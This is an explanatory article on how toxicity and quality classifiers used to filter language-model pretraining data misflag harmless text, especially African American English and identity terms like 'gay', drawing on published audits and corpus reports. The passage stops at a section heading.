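# What happens when a biased classifier's judgments are written into pretraining data

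## How a classifier's score enters pretraining data

A large language model learns most of its language and general knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. It learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge collection of text, the corpus, from the tokens before it. Developers call the result a base model, and later fine-tune it to follow instructions or refuse certain requests. Most of the corpus comes from the web. Before training starts, developers use automated classifiers to score how harmful, or how good, each page is. They delete pages that score badly, keep them with a warning label, or show them to the model less often. The classifiers make mistakes, and they flag harmless text more often when it is in some dialects or contains certain words for social groups. How much these errors affect the trained model depends on the steps between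 the page and the corpus.

Pretraining data is drawn from too many web pages for people to check by hand. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has been running since 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens made from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection began with 245 billion raw pages for its model Beam and still had 97 billion after deleting exact duplicates. A person who spent one minute on each remaining page, without breaks, would need about 185,000 years. People therefore look at samples, and software scores the rest. Here, "rater" means any such software, whether it scores text for toxicity, other harm or quality.

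### The path of one page

Suppose someone writes a blog post about a family quarrel, with some swearing. It arrives as HTML, and a first program strips out the menus and markup. A second checks the web address against a blocklist of adult sites. A third estimates the language, and the FineWeb pipeline of Penedo and colleagues keeps a page only if this program gives English a score of at least 0.65. The pipeline then applies crude rules about form, such as dropping a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in a punctuation mark. It also removes near-copies of other pages.

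Rules like these remove most pages. For its *Olmo 3* (2025) model, the Allen Institute for AI started with 252.6 billion web documents. Such rules left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. If the blog post remains, a trained classifier scores it next. Some developers score the whole document, while others split it into segments and score each one. They then compare each score with a threshold, the score at which they treat the text as flagged.

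### What produces the score

The simplest rater is a word list. C4, an early and still widely used web corpus, left out every page that contained any word from a public list of "bad words". Such a list can't take context into account. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found "bitch" many times in a set of historical newspapers, and every time it meant a dog or some other animal. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering as a safeguard for openly released models, a blocklist alone removed 9.36% of the documents for a late phase of training. When a trained classifier re-examined the documents the list had flagged, the share removed fell to 4.96%.

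Prompting a language model is one of the more expensive ways to score pages. Developers give a general-purpose model the page and written scoring instructions. Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of scientific papers. Developers are therefore already deciding which kinds of writing score well when they word the prompt.

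Scoring a whole corpus this way takes too much compute, so developers usually train a small classifier to imitate the large model. Penedo and colleagues trained one on 410,000 of the Llama scores and ran it over all 15 trillion tokens in 6,000 GPU-hours. *Common Corpus* (2025) reports that Celadon, a small toxicity classifier, scores 100,000 samples in 5 minutes, with accuracy comparable to that of the language model it imitates, which takes 3.4 hours. At those speeds, if each document counts as one sample, Beam's 97 billion documents would take the small classifier about 81,000 hours and the large model about 3.3 million.

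The FineWeb classifier reached an F1 score of 82% (a measure that combines how many of the right pages it finds with how few wrong ones it includes), but Llama supplied the "right" answers. The score therefore measures agreement with Llama, and when the classifier repeats one of Llama's regular mistakes, that counts as correct. For Beam, Reflection likewise had a strong language model label several hundred thousand documents, then trained a small classifier on the labels.

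Harm raters and quality raters work the same way but measure different things. Harm raters score pages for hate, threats, sexual content and the like. Quality raters estimate how closely a page resembles the text developers want more of, which varies between developers. For *Olmo 3*, the positive examples were mostly chatbot conversations and answers from a forum where people explain things simply, and the negative examples were ordinary web pages. FineWeb's rater scores educational value. When Reflection tried that rater on a small, deliberately difficult set of pages that its own staff had sorted into good and bad, it scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. This is little evidence that the FineWeb rater is bad, since it was built for another purpose, but it does show how loosely "quality" is defined. Judgments of quality and harm can also overlap. Quality raters are liable to mark down well-written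 documents on taboo subjects, so Reflection included some in its test set.

### Thresholds and false positives

In an invented example, a developer has 100 texts, 10 of them harmful, and a classifier that scores each text between 0 and 1. A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags as harmful.

| | Texts | Flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | Flagged at a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
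| Harmful | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Harmless | 90 | 9 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 17 | 7 |
| False positive rate | | 9 of 90 = 10% | 2 of 90 = 2.2% |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the rater flags. At the lower threshold it is only 10%, but 9 of the 17 flagged texts are harmless. Harmful text is rare in this example, as it is on most of the web, so even a modest error rate on the harmless majority produces a large share of the flagged texts. Raising the threshold removes most of the harmless texts from the flagged set but also lets through half of the harmful ones.

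An overall rate can also hide a large difference between groups. Suppose 10 of the 90 harmless texts are in African American English (AAE), the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use. If the rater flags 3 of these and 6 of the other 80 at a threshold of 0.5, the overall rate is still 10%, but the rate is 30% for AAE texts and 7.5% for the rest.

Developers who care most about harm accept false positives. *Deep Ignorance* describes filters that deliberately remove too much in order to miss as little as possible; the blocklist removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) score each text with both a prompted model and a small classifier and keep the higher score. This catches more unsafe text, but a false alarm from either rater is enough to give a safe text an unsafe score.

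### Removed, labelled or reweighted

If the blog post scores above a harm threshold, the developers usually filter it out of the corpus, so the model is never trained on it.

The alternative is to keep the post and mark it. Maini and colleagues insert a special token, meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random positions in every segment they have scored as unsafe. The markers amount to 5% of the segment's length, and text scored as safe never receives one. When the trained model generates text, their software checks at each step how likely the marker is to follow each candidate continuation, and discards the half where it is most likely. Such a marker is called a control token, and training on text that carries it is called labelled pretraining, or conditional training. According to Arnett and colleagues, Google also added control tokens to part of the training data for its PaLM 2 model,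 based on scores from the toxicity service Perspective API. Under labelling, a false positive removes no text from the corpus, but the model is trained on harmless writing marked as potentially unsafe.

Quality scores more often change how many times the model sees a page. *Olmo 3* divides its web text into 24 topics, and each topic into 20 tiers by quality score. In its example curve, the bottom 40% is removed and the top 5% appears seven times. Reflection kept the top nine of twenty tiers for Beam's English web text and repeated the best of it about twice. Such a scheme has more than one cutoff, so a small drop in the ranking can reduce how often a page is repeated without removing it.

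### A documented recipe: Apertus

Developers of commercial models seldom publish these details. Apertus, a family of open language models from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre CSCS, is an exception, down to the classifiers themselves. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, describe pretraining on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. In nine of the languages, English among them, they removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores. The scores came about as follows:

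1. Arnett and colleagues annotated about 15 passages by hand. They gave each a score from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: bias by race or origin, by gender or sexuality, by religion and by disability, and violence.
2. They refined a prompt against these annotations and had Llama 3.1 score 2 million passages. The passages came from a public-domain collection, most of it from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.
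3. The Apertus team turned the scores into a yes or no. Any total above 0 counted as toxic. For Chinese they added a set of labelled comments about sexism.
4. For each language they trained a small neural network on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic examples. Its input was a numerical summary of the text from XLM-RoBERTa, an existing multilingual model.
5. They ran these classifiers over the web documents and cut off the top 5% in each language.

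A few human decisions about old books and newspapers therefore influence which modern web pages are deleted. Llama 3.1's labels are not neutral either. Arnett and colleagues found that the model was very sensitive to any description of violent events, and that violence drew more scores above 0 than any other dimension. Because any score above 0 counted as toxic, a sober newspaper account of a battle could have entered the training set as an example of toxicity. The Apertus team chose the version of each classifier that was most accurate on held-out examples from the same labelled sets. That accuracy does not measure the false positive rate on web pages, let alone on the web pages of one group of speakers.

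A cut at 5% also removes the same share of documents however many are toxic. If 1% of the Polish documents were toxic, at least four out of five deletions would be false positives. If 10% were, at least half of the toxic documents would stay. Other developers fix the score threshold and let the share removed vary. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), on a small Hindi model, describes setting aside every document with a toxicity score of 4 or more, a total of 498,892 out of 83.6 million (0.6%). Those documents were on average nearly three times as long as the rest, perhaps because a longer text gives a rater more to react to.

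The Apertus team exempted code, mathematics and two English collections that an educational-quality rater had already selected from its toxicity filter. As a result, much of the English text went through a quality filter but no toxicity filter. Text in most of the 1,811 languages went through neither. CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* explains that the new version continues the pretraining of the first, with 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. Apertus 1.5 therefore builds on a model whose training text lacked whatever the 2025 filter had removed.

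### From one page to a corpus

If a rater wrongly flags the blog post, the model loses only one page out of billions. But the rater applies the same function to every page, so whatever feature raised the post's score will also raise the score of every other page that shares it. Suppose a variety of English makes up 1% of a pool of 97 billion pages, nearly all of them harmless, and the rater's false positive rate is ten percentage points higher on that variety than on the rest. The rater would wrongly flag about 97 million more harmless pages than if the rates were equal.

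Reflection measured a similar effect on material unrelated to dialect. The company applied a common set of quality rules, at the usual thresholds, to the mathematics, science and code pages it had chosen to keep. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each domain, about 1.8 trillion in all, or 13% of the unique text in Beam's corpus. Losing any one page of formulas would make no difference, but a developer who applied those rules to the whole web, as many have, would end up with a corpus short of technical writing and would not learn this from looking at single pages.

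The same can happen to the writing of a group of people. The trained model may then show the same disparity between groups as its rater (inheritance) or a larger one (amplification). Any report of amplification has to specify whether the disparity is larger than in the rater's scores or in the unfiltered corpus.

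## Where the errors come from: annotators, identity terms and dialect

Most small toxicity classifiers learn from labelled examples. Researchers collect comments or tweets, pay people (annotators) to judge whether each one is toxic, and train the classifier to predict those judgments. Errors can enter when researchers choose the texts and when annotators label them. Nearly all measurements of these errors come from comments and tweets, which are much shorter than most web pages, so the error rates don't apply directly to a pretraining corpus. The causes probably do apply, since developers train many of the models that rate pretraining text in much the same way.

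### Identity terms

An identity term is a word that names a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the toxicity-scoring service Perspective API, found early on that such words could distort a score. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examines a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Annotators had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. Early versions of the classifier gave a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man".

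The cause was visible in the word counts. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the held-out test set, then roughly 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic. A classifier that raises its score whenever the word appears will predict those labels fairly well, and the training data contains few harmless uses to correct it. Among other terms, "queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as overall and "Muslim" twice as common, while "feminist" was equally common in both and "bisexual" was rarer in the toxic ones. The false associations depended on whom people happened to insult on Wikipedia talk pages.

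An ordinary test set hides this error because it has the same imbalance as the training data. Dixon and colleagues therefore wrote sentence templates, some harmless ("I am a [term] person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all [term]"), and filled them with terms from a list of 51. This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Only the term changes within a template, so a classifier that relies on meaning should make the same errors for every term. They computed the false positive rate for each term and added up the absolute differences from the overall rate.

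They then tested the explanation by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the worst-affected terms, about 3.6% more data. The summed distances fell by 29%, whereas adding the same number of randomly chosen passages raised them by 5%. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed in either case. The shortage of harmless examples was therefore a cause of the error, though most of the unevenness remained.

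False positive rates also depend on the threshold, and developers choose different ones. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, got round this by comparing rankings. Their basic measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmless text scores lower than a randomly chosen toxic one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. They calculated it in three ways for each group:

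- Subgroup AUC compares harmless and toxic texts that all mention the group. A low value means the classifier can't tell them apart.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless texts that mention the group with toxic texts that don't. A low value predicts false positives.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares toxic texts that mention the group with harmless texts that don't. A low value predicts missed abuse.

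A fourth measure, the negative average equality gap, compares the scores of harmless texts that mention the group with those of harmless texts that don't. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and at 0.5 every text that mentions the group scores higher than every text that doesn't. The table gives results on the template sentences for the first version of Perspective's toxicity model and for the sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with extra harmless examples.

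| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Gap between harmless texts, version 1 | Gap between harmless texts, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

In version 1, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence about someone else 57% of the time. By version 6 that had dropped to 9%. The last column is less encouraging, since a value of 0.47 means that when both sentences were harmless, the one with "gay" still scored higher in about 97% of comparisons. A developer who uses a high threshold might never notice this. But when a filter removes a fixed share of pages, as the one for Apertus does, a small upward shift in score may determine which harmless pages it removes.

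The scores depended more on how an identity term was spelled than on which group it named. In version 1, harmless sentences with "lgbt" scored higher than most other harmless sentences, and those with "lgbtq" scored lower.

Borkan and colleagues also collected 1.8 million real comments from online forums and had annotators rate them all for toxicity and label 450,000 for the groups they mentioned. Jigsaw released the dataset publicly. Annotators rated 8% of all comments as toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality and 21% of those that mentioned transgender people. People do write more abuse in conversations about these groups, so part of what a classifier learns from such data is true. The classifier errs when it applies the average to a comment that contains no abuse.

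On these real comments, version 6 improved mainly on those under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of its extra examples. It changed much less across comments of all lengths. It did not improve even on short comments about groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples, such as Black and Asian people.

### How researchers infer dialect

To test whether a classifier penalises African American English (AAE), researchers need texts known to be in AAE. Tweets aren't labelled by dialect, so most of the studies rely on a statistical model from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016).

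They started with 59.2 million tweets from 2013 that carried a location in the United States. For each one they looked up the census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people, and noted what shares of its residents were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. They averaged these shares over each user's tweets. The model then learned four vocabularies, one for each group, by assigning every word in every tweet to one of them. The probability that a word belongs to group k's vocabulary is proportional to

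(how common the word is in vocabulary k) × (n_k + 10 × s_k) / (n + 10)

where n is the number of other words in the tweet, n_k is the number of those already assigned to k, and s_k is group k's share of the population where the user tweets. The 10 is a setting that the researchers chose. In effect, the neighbourhood counts for as much as ten words of text.

The model did capture real features of AAE. Blodgett and colleagues tested 31 spellings that earlier research had linked to AAE pronunciation, such as "sholl" for "sure" and "iont" for "I don't". Thirty were at least as common in the vocabulary of Black neighbourhoods as elsewhere, and thirteen were at least a hundred times as common. Sentences like "I be tripping", where "be" marks a habit, were also about twelve times as frequent in tweets from users the model linked to that vocabulary as in tweets from users it linked to the white one.

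For a single tweet, though, the AAE label can be unreliable. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, note that a message can get a high AAE score because of its words or because of where its author lives. In a typical short tweet, the neighbourhood strongly affects the score. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, selected tweets that the model rated at least 80% likely to be AAE. With links and usernames removed, one of the printed examples is just "Smh", a common internet abbreviation for "shaking my head".

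A subtler problem is that the same word can raise both the dialect model's score and the toxicity classifier's. A swear word that is more frequent in Black neighbourhoods raises a tweet's AAE score, and if annotators tend to call it offensive, it also raises the toxicity score. The two scores will then rise together even if nothing else about the dialect affects the classifier. A cutoff of 80% also selects the most distinctive AAE and leaves out people who switch between varieties, so the measured gap may be larger than the gap for an average speaker.

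### Dialect and the labels on tweets

The errors start with how tweets are collected, before anyone labels them. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a survey by Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), notes that harmful posts make up at most about 3% of Twitter. Researchers who sample at random therefore have to read many posts to find a few harmful ones, so many search for keywords instead. One widely used set of 24,783 tweets, from 2017, began with a crowdsourced dictionary of hate-speech terms. Some of those terms are everyday words for many AAE speakers, and AAE ended up over-represented in the set.

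Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined that set and a 2018 set of about 100,000 tweets. The model's estimate that a tweet was in AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first set and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the second. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) They trained a neural network on each set and measured how often it gave these labels to tweets that annotators had labelled otherwise.

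| Training set and false label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 set, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2018 set, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

On the 2017 set, the classifier had a false positive rate of 46.3% on AAE tweets. It was still more accurate on them (94.3%) than on white-aligned tweets (87.5%), whose language the dialect model links to white neighbourhoods. Anyone who checked only accuracy would have concluded that it worked better for AAE. Since only 5.7% of the AAE test tweets were misclassified, at most about 12% of them can have had a label other than "offensive". The classifier had hardly any harmless AAE to learn from, much as the Wikipedia classifier had few harmless uses of "gay" in its training data.

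These false positive rates are also calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct, so they don't count harmless AAE tweets that both the annotators and the classifier labeled offensive. The real rates could therefore be higher.

Sap and colleagues next ran the classifiers on tweets that had not been selected for abuse. The one trained on the 2017 set gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, against 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. To avoid relying on the dialect model, they repeated the test on 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who had stated their race. The averages were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users, so the ratio fell from about 2.1 to 1.5. Some of that drop is expected, because many African Americans tweet in AAE only sometimes or never, and some may come from the overlap between the dialect model and the classifier.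 A gap remains without the dialect model, but the researchers treat it as bias by assuming, without measuring, that the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier on each of five labelled datasets. They then ran all five classifiers on tweets by people whose language the dialect model linked strongly to Black or to white neighbourhoods.

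| Who labelled the training tweets | Number of tweets | Category | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers, with an outside review | 16,849 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | 6,909 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Crowdworkers in the United States | 24,783 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| The researchers | 20,360 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
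| Crowdworkers, 48% of them in Venezuela | 91,951 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

Choosing annotators for their expertise did not remove the gap. The classifier trained on the activists' labels flagged black-aligned tweets for sexism at almost twice the rate of the other tweets. Across the five datasets, black-aligned tweets were flagged less often in only one category of abuse, racism in the oldest dataset, where both rates were below half a percent.

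A few very common words seem to explain a good part of the disparity, and other features of the tweets some of the rest. A reclaimed spelling of the n-word appeared in 2.25% of the black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing that word, most gaps shrank and some reversed. The classifier trained on the American crowdworkers' labels, for example, classified 57.8% of the black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. But among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on the largest set classified 7.4% of black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 2.7% of white-aligned ones, a larger ratio than among tweets overall. Davidson and colleagues caution that they had no independent record of which tweets were abusive, so they can't rule out that the two collections differed in how much abuse they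 contained.

The clearest evidence that annotators contribute to the error is an experiment in the 2019 paper by Sap and colleagues. They took 1,351 tweets and asked three separate groups of crowdworkers whether each one was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its likely dialect, with instructions to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. The third had to consider the author's likely race directly. The answers for AAE tweets were:

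| What the annotators knew | "Yes, it could offend someone" | "Yes, it offends me" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The tweets were identical, so the difference comes from what the annotators knew. For the "offends me" question, only the drop in the third group was statistically significant. Some annotators may have answered more mildly to avoid seeming prejudiced, and about three quarters of all the annotators were white. Even so, the experiment shows that a label partly reflects the annotator's guess about the speaker. A classifier that receives only text learns that guess as a property of the words.

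### Who the annotators are

Labels may depend on what annotators believe as well as what they know. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested this in two US studies, reported in *Annotators with Attitudes*. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts: five in AAE, five with swearing and five with anti-Black content, chosen so that no post fit more than one category. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, and each post had ratings from two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. Participants in both studies also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including items from an established scale of racist beliefs.

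Annotators' beliefs mattered most for anti-Black posts. In the first study, annotators with higher racist-beliefs scores rated these posts as less racist (correlation −0.57), as did conservative annotators (−0.44). Annotators who valued tradition were more likely to take offence at swearing (0.25), as were conservatives (0.17).

The results for AAE were much weaker. Annotators who scored higher on racist beliefs rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, and no trait was significantly related to how offensive people found these posts. In the second study, where AAE posts could also contain swearing or slurs, conservatives and traditionalists rated them as more offensive, but these effects were also small. Black and white annotators did not differ in how offensive they found AAE. This surprised Sap and colleagues, who suggest it may reflect varied attitudes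 within the Black community and the spread of AAE among other speakers online.

This makes it doubtful that hiring more Black annotators would by itself remove the dialect error, and suggests that individual prejudice accounts for only a modest part of it. Selecting tweets by keyword and the lack of context probably matter more, although nobody in these studies measured all the causes together.

The same paper includes a small case study of Perspective API. On anti-Black posts, the service's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators low in them, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). On AAE posts, the scores correlated more strongly with the ratings of annotators who believed in one correct way of using English. Sap and colleagues call this a pilot study, and the correlations are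 low for every group. The results hint that a classifier's scores can reflect the views of some annotators more than others. Most dataset builders average the ratings into one label for each text, which removes any record of whose views the label reflects.

### Raters tested since 2024

The classifiers in those studies are old, but newer ones still make similar errors. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) tested six scoring tools on tweets, YouTube film reviews and two collections of interviews. Three of the tools scored toxicity: Perspective API, the open classifier Detoxify, and a version of Detoxify trained to reduce bias. Most of the tools rated a text as more toxic or negative the more AAE expressions it contained, even after the researchers controlled for grammar, vocabulary and meaning. The effect was weaker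 in the spoken interviews than in the online text.

One of their examples, "I can't forget you", contains no slur, swear word or identity term. Detoxify gave it a toxicity score of 0.03, and the version trained to reduce bias gave it 0.02. When the researchers respelled it as "Cant fuhgit you", the scores rose to 0.76 and 0.53. Perspective API's score rose from 0.04 to 0.24. An unfamiliar spelling is apparently enough to raise the score, perhaps because "fuhgit" shares its first letters with a common swear word. Training aimed at identity terms would do little to correct this error.

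Ghimire tested toxic-bert, another widely used open classifier trained on Jigsaw data, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard English. The mean toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English. Half of the AAE tweets scored below about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets accounts for the higher mean. The mean "identity hate" score was nearly nine times as high for AAE, although both means were low (0.046 and 0.005). Ghimire used the same dialect model as the earlier studies and assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. Some of the gap may therefore come from genuinely abusive tweets, or from swear words that raised both scores.

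Larger models still make these errors. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open moderation systems, from a word list to two recent language models built for safety screening, in eleven languages. They used pairs of hateful and harmless statements that look alike, such as a slur used as an attack and the same slur used with affection. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

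Sabadin and colleagues also cite an earlier English test in which four classifiers almost always classified harmless swearing correctly but labelled most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs as hateful. Training data contains many examples of swearing for emphasis but few of slurs used affectionately, so these errors seem to come from the same shortage of harmless examples that Dixon and colleagues found for "gay".

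So far the errors have mostly been over-flagging, but that is not a general rule. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) audited filters that check the prompts people type into image generators. They used a language model to rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts from standard American English into five other varieties, then compared how three filters treated each version. The filters were NSFW-T, a small open classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service.

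| Variety of English | NSFW-T: harmless prompts flagged | LatentGuard: harmful prompts flagged | OpenAI: harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged twice as many harmless prompts in AAE as in standard English, but only half as many in Jamaican English. LatentGuard caught more of the harmful prompts in most varieties than in standard English, but it also flagged more of the harmless AAE prompts (8.1%, compared with 3.8% in standard English). OpenAI's service missed more harmful prompts in AAE and Jamaican English, and flagged about 0.2% of harmless prompts in every variety. If a system with that pattern were used to filter pretraining data,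 it would remove almost no harmless AAE but leave in slightly more of the harmful AAE than of the harmful standard English.

To check whether the filters were reacting to unusual text in general, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until they were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were on a numerical similarity measure. The typos barely changed how often NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts. When the researchers trained a similar classifier on standard English alone, it over-flagged harmless dialect prompts by an average of 11 percentage points. A classifier can therefore acquire this error without any mislabelled AAE texts, just because its training data contains no AAE.

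The prompts are the weak point of the audit, since no native AAE speaker wrote or checked them. In one, a boy who is "exhausted" in the standard version becomes "tired as hell" in the AAE version, which adds a mild swear word. The researchers translated every prompt back into standard English and found that its toxicity and meaning had hardly changed, but translating back could also remove such additions. The exact percentages may not hold for prompts written by AAE speakers. Flaws in the prompts are less likely to explain the differences between filters, because all three received the same prompts.

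## Which web text toxicity and harm raters flag

Tweets and image prompts don't represent the web well, because many web pages are adverts, spam or pornography. If a rater flags more pages about one group than about another, it may be reacting to the group's name. But pages about that group may also be sexual or abusive more often, in which case the higher rate is partly correct. Audits of web text rarely separate these explanations, so their percentages usually don't show how much of the difference is due to bias.

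### What the C4 word list removed

The list of "bad words" used to filter C4 was originally made to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without the list. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but those pages held 21% of the tokens. They averaged about 1,400 tokens each, compared with 430 for the pages that stayed. A long page is more likely to contain at least one listed word, so the filter removes long documents more often, whatever their subject.

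Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen of the clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the rest contained hate speech, but others covered medicine, law, religion, gaming and infant care. A single use of the word "sex" is enough to remove a page of health advice.

Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. When the researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% and 36% respectively to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. So the list mostly removed the kind of page its users wanted to remove, but also a substantial minority of harmless ones. With a sample this small, the shares could easily be off by ten percentage points.

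Dodge and colleagues labeled each page with the variety of English that Blodgett and colleagues' dialect model rated most likely. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English.

These removal rates include pornographic and hateful pages, so they aren't false positive rates. The list also contains a reclaimed spelling of the n-word, which can mark a page as AAE and get it removed. The dialect model was trained on tweets, so its labels for whole web pages are uncertain.

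The list also can't be the main reason C4 contains so little AAE. Only 0.07% of the finished corpus, about 255,000 pages, had the AAE label. If the list removed 42% of the pages with that label, there were about 440,000 before it ran, still only 0.11% of the pool. Either AAE pages were already rare on the crawled web, or earlier steps had removed them, or the dialect model fails to recognise AAE in longer texts.

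### Whose names the filters remove

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran seven filters on the same web text from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They drew five samples of roughly 100,000 English documents and used software to find people's names. They then matched the names to entries in Wikidata, an open database linked to Wikipedia, to get each person's gender and origin. The study's "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonised countries and from minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. An average sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people, two thirds of which were of Western men.

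Two of the seven filters scored quality. The other five looked for harm, and removed these shares of the mentions:

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
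| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

The classifier for Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, was trained on Jigsaw's comments. Developers used profanity-check, a small open classifier, on another corpus, the Pile.

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the harm filters always remove women at a higher rate than men. This holds for each filter when both groups of women are pooled, but the size of the gap varies widely. Profanity-check removed Western women about four times as often as Western men. For Perspective API, the difference was only four or five mentions in a sample of 128,000.

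The effect on the make-up of the corpus is also small. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after filtering with the C4 list. Stranisci and Hardmeier removed only the sentence with the match, so the loss would be larger under C4's own rule, which deletes the whole page.

Part of the gap comes from pornography. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose names the harm filters removed, but it wasn't among the top five for Western women in the full samples. A developer who wants to exclude pornography would call many of those removals correct, but the study doesn't separate them from the removal of, say, a film review that mentions an actress and a nude scene. It also covers only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, so it doesn't measure how filters treat a page about "a gay man" or "Muslim women".

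### How far the filters agree

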